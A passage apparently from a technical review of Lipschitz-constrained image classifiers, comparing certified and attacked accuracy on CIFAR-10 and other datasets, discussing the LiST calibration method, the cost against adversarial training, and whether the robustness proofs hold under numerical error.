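| L = 16 (2026) | CIFAR-10 | 85.5 | 47.2 | AutoAttack, 0.5 | 46.1 |
| L = 32 (2026) | CIFAR-10 | 86.7 | 30.8 | AutoAttack, 0.5 | 41.9 |
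| L = 128 (2026) | CIFAR-10 | 88.6 | 0.8 | AutoAttack, 0.5 | 32.8 |
| LiST, offset 0 (2026) | CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 34.5 | AutoAttack, 0.5 | 43.3 |
| LiST, offset 3 (2026) | CIFAR-10 | 76.9 | 63.1 | AutoAttack, 0.5 | 53.0 |
| LiST, offset 0 (2026) | CIFAR-100 | 57.3 | 10.4 | AutoAttack, 0.5 | 21.3 |
| LiST, offset 0 (2026) | Tiny ImageNet | 42.8 | 12.9 | AutoAttack, 0.5 | 21.5 |
| Ordinary training (2026) | CIFAR-10 | 93.0 | None | AutoAttack, 0.5 | 0.3 |
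| PGD adversarial training (2026) | CIFAR-10 | 87.0 | None | AutoAttack, 0.5 | 61.9 |

Raising L from 1 to 4 improved all three accuracies. At L = 1 the scores are so close together that widening the gap between them lowers the cross-entropy by about the same amount on every image, whether or not the network classifies it correctly, so training puts little emphasis on correcting the hard images. Above 4, clean accuracy kept rising while the other two fell.

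Certified accuracy fell much faster than attacked accuracy because the lead required for a proof grows in proportion to L. For a perturbation of size 36/255, the required lead is 0.8 at L = 4, 6.4 at L = 32 and 25.6 at L = 128. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is already below 0.002 at a lead of 6.4, so training can reduce it very little by raising the lead to 25.6.

LiST, or Lipschitz Scaling Training, chooses L automatically so that the network's confidence matches how often it is right. After each pass through the data, it finds the temperature that would best correct the network's probabilities on held-out images and divides L by it, so an overconfident network gets a tighter limit. On CIFAR-10, starting values from 0.01 to 10 all led to an L of about 35. That network has well-calibrated probabilities but poor certified accuracy, so Chiron and colleagues also trained with an offset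 of 3 in the loss to widen the gaps.

With this offset, LiST performed much like the fixed limit of 4, with 1.2 points less clean accuracy, 0.9 more certified accuracy and 1.2 more accuracy under attack. Its advantage was in calibration, where confidence differed from accuracy by 1.2 points on average, compared with 13.5 for the fixed limit.

The certified accuracy of LiST without an offset is uncertain. The main results give an average of 34.5% over three runs, with a spread of 1.8 points, but a later table gives 25.8% for what appears to be the same setting. Results from networks with fixed limits suggest about 29% at that value of L.

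The same ℓ2 budget, spread evenly, also changes each pixel less in a larger image. Tiny ImageNet images are 64 × 64 pixels, so a perturbation of length 36/255 changes each value by about a third of a brightness step, half as much as on CIFAR-10. The lower accuracy on Tiny ImageNet therefore comes from the harder task, not from a larger change to each pixel.

Clean and certified accuracy both rose by about five points from BCOP to LiST with an offset. This gain understates the field's progress, since Chiron and colleagues were aiming at calibration and trained only on the original images. Brau and colleagues report that generated images have raised certified accuracy by up to eight points. They also cite Prach and Lampert's measurement that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about five points. At that rate, eight points would take about three times as much data.

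More training data does not always raise certified accuracy. When Chiron and colleagues increased LiST's training set from 5,000 to 50,000 images, clean accuracy rose from 71.7% to 86.9%, but attacked accuracy rose only from 39.6% to 41.5%, and certified accuracy fell from 37.4% to 25.8%. With the extra data, the method raised L from 12.9 to 34.7.

### How much a better attack could remove

BCOP is the clearest case because the attack and the proof appear to use the same perturbation budget. Of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the network classifies 7,216 correctly. PGD finds adversarial versions of 804 of these, which leaves 6,412. The proof rules out adversarial versions of 5,826, so 586 images remain undecided. If the proof is sound, no attack within this budget could lower the network's accuracy more than 5.9 points below the PGD result. The adversarially trained network in the table has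 no such guarantee.

Li and colleagues' released code also includes the pointwise and boundary attacks, which do not use gradients. Running them in addition to PGD could lower the upper end of the undecided range.

For LiST, the attack uses perturbations of size 0.5 and the proof covers 36/255, so the two accuracy figures aren't directly comparable. As a rough estimate for an offset of 3, accuracy under attack would be about 70% at 36/255 if it fell linearly from 76.9% with no perturbation to 53.0% at 0.5. That is seven points above the certified figure.

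At the looser limits, we can set a minimum for the gap between proved and measured accuracy without interpolation. A smaller attack budget can't make a network easier to fool, so at L = 128 at least about 32.8% of the images should also survive AutoAttack at 36/255. The proof covers only 0.8%, which leaves at least 32 points undecided. At L = 32, the minimum gap is 11 points. A global Lipschitz bound is therefore informative about robustness only when the limit is tight enough for training to produce the leads the proof needs.

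### What the proof costs

Chiron and colleagues' table allows a comparison with adversarial training in the same norm, at the same budget and under the same attack. The adversarially trained network and the network with a Lipschitz limit of L = 32 have almost equal clean accuracy, at 87.0% and 86.7%. Under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, their accuracy falls to 61.9% and 41.9%, a gap of 20 points. LiST with an offset of 3 narrows this gap to 8.8 points but loses 10 points of clean accuracy.

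The true loss of accuracy may be larger, because this adversarial baseline looks weak. At nearly the same ℓ2 budget, Rice and colleagues reached 71.6% with early stopping and 68.9% without early stopping. They used PGD, which usually gives somewhat higher figures than AutoAttack, but that is unlikely to account for the whole ten-point gap.

At 36/255, linear interpolation puts accuracy under attack at about 80% for the adversarially trained network and about 70% for LiST with the offset, while the proof covers 63%. By this estimate, the provable network is about ten points less accurate under attack, and its robustness is undecided on another 7% of images, which it classifies correctly under attack but the proof does not cover.

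Part of the ten points may come from the training objective. None of these Lipschitz networks trained on adversarial images, and their losses reward a wide gap at the clean image. They also needed many more passes through the data. On CIFAR-10, LiST took about 2,200 passes and adversarial training took 200, although each adversarial pass takes several times as much computation. Once trained, a Lipschitz network certifies an image in one forward pass. Randomized smoothing, which can certify any classifier, has to classify many noisy copies of each image, and its guarantee holds only with high probability.

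### AutoAttack in a norm the network was not built for

Liang and Huang report a much worse result in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*. In their AutoAttack test, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, Li and colleagues' best published CIFAR-10 network kept only 8.4% accuracy, compared with 59.5% for the best models Liang and Huang cite. The network's clean accuracy of 72.2% matches that of the large BCOP network.

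Li and colleagues trained the BCOP network for ℓ2, on pixel values from 0 to 1, with a loss that stops rewarding a wider gap once an image has a guaranteed radius of 0.5. The ℓ∞ attack can make changes with an ℓ2 length of 1.74. These changes don't point exactly in the worst ℓ2 direction, because the attacker has to change each pixel by the same amount to use the whole budget. But if the gradient's entries follow a bell curve, the attack is only about 20% less efficient and does as much damage as a well-aimed ℓ2 perturbation of length 1.4. That is nearly three times the radius of 0.5 used in training, so one would expect a collapse.

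The models with 59.5% accuracy, in contrast, were trained against ℓ∞ attacks, and one of the methods that Liang and Huang cite also used additional unlabelled images. The 51-point difference therefore reflects the norm, the budget and the data as well as the method. In Chiron and colleagues' comparison, Lipschitz networks trail by 9 to 20 points when tested in the norm they were designed for. Running the same ℓ∞ attack on a network adversarially trained for an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 would be a cleaner test of the norm mismatch.

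Liang and Huang also object that BCOP and GroupSort change the architecture, so any gain in robustness might come from that change rather than from the smaller norms. Chiron and colleagues' networks with fixed limits help to answer this objection because they share one architecture and differ only in the limit L. Tightening L from 128 to 4 raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 32.8% to 51.8% but lowered clean accuracy by 10.4 points. The limit itself therefore matters, at least in ℓ2. The rise from 0.3% for the ordinary network to 32.8% at L = 128 is harder to interpret because the architecture and the norms both change.

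### Whether the proofs hold on a computer

A proof that L is at most 1 assumes that every layer satisfies its limit, but BCOP's matrices are only approximately orthogonal after 20 Björck steps. A singular value that starts at 0.0001 reaches about 0.32 instead of 1. Singla and Feizi object that errors in the projections carry over into the finished kernel and that BCOP does not bound these errors.

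These errors probably weaken the network more than they weaken the proof. If all the singular values start below √3, the Björck iteration keeps them at or below 1, so stopping early can leave a matrix that shrinks some directions but not one that stretches any. BCOP builds a projection by multiplying some of this matrix's columns by their transpose, so the projection scales each direction by a factor between 0 and 1. In each direction, the convolution piece outputs a weighted average of the image and its shifted copy, and this average cannot be longer than its inputs. In exact arithmetic, the piece therefore stays 1-Lipschitz even though it is no longer orthogonal.

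Truncating the exponential series is less safe, because the resulting matrix can stretch a perturbation slightly. If A is the matrix θ − θᵀ and the series keeps k terms, the error is at most ‖A‖ᵏ/k!. With ‖A‖ = 1 and six terms, each layer's constant could be too high by 0.14%, which compounds to about 2.5% over 18 layers.

Underestimates from power iteration are a more serious problem. If the estimated norm of each of 18 layers is 1% too low, the guaranteed radius comes out about 20% too large. Brau and colleagues recommend methods that approach the norm from above, such as Gram iteration, which repeatedly multiplies the matrix by its transpose and takes a root of the result's Frobenius norm. For the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), successive bounds are 2.449, 2.300 and 2.2884, and the true norm is 2.2882.

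The proof must also account for any processing of the image before the first layer. If a network divides pixel values by a standard deviation of 0.25, it multiplies every perturbation by 4. Leaving out that factor would inflate the reported radius from 9/255 to 36/255.

Software errors can invalidate a certificate even when the mathematics is right. Brau and colleagues describe a study by Tobler and colleagues, who wrote a formally verified certifier and found exploitable flaws in the reference code for GloRo, a well-known training method for certifiable networks. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, although an attack could find adversarial versions within that distance at an even higher rate. Flaws that can be exploited deliberately may not affect ordinary benchmark results as much. But LipNeXt trains at reduced numerical precision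 to save computation, so its guarantee depends on rounding errors throughout the process as well as in the final radius calculation.
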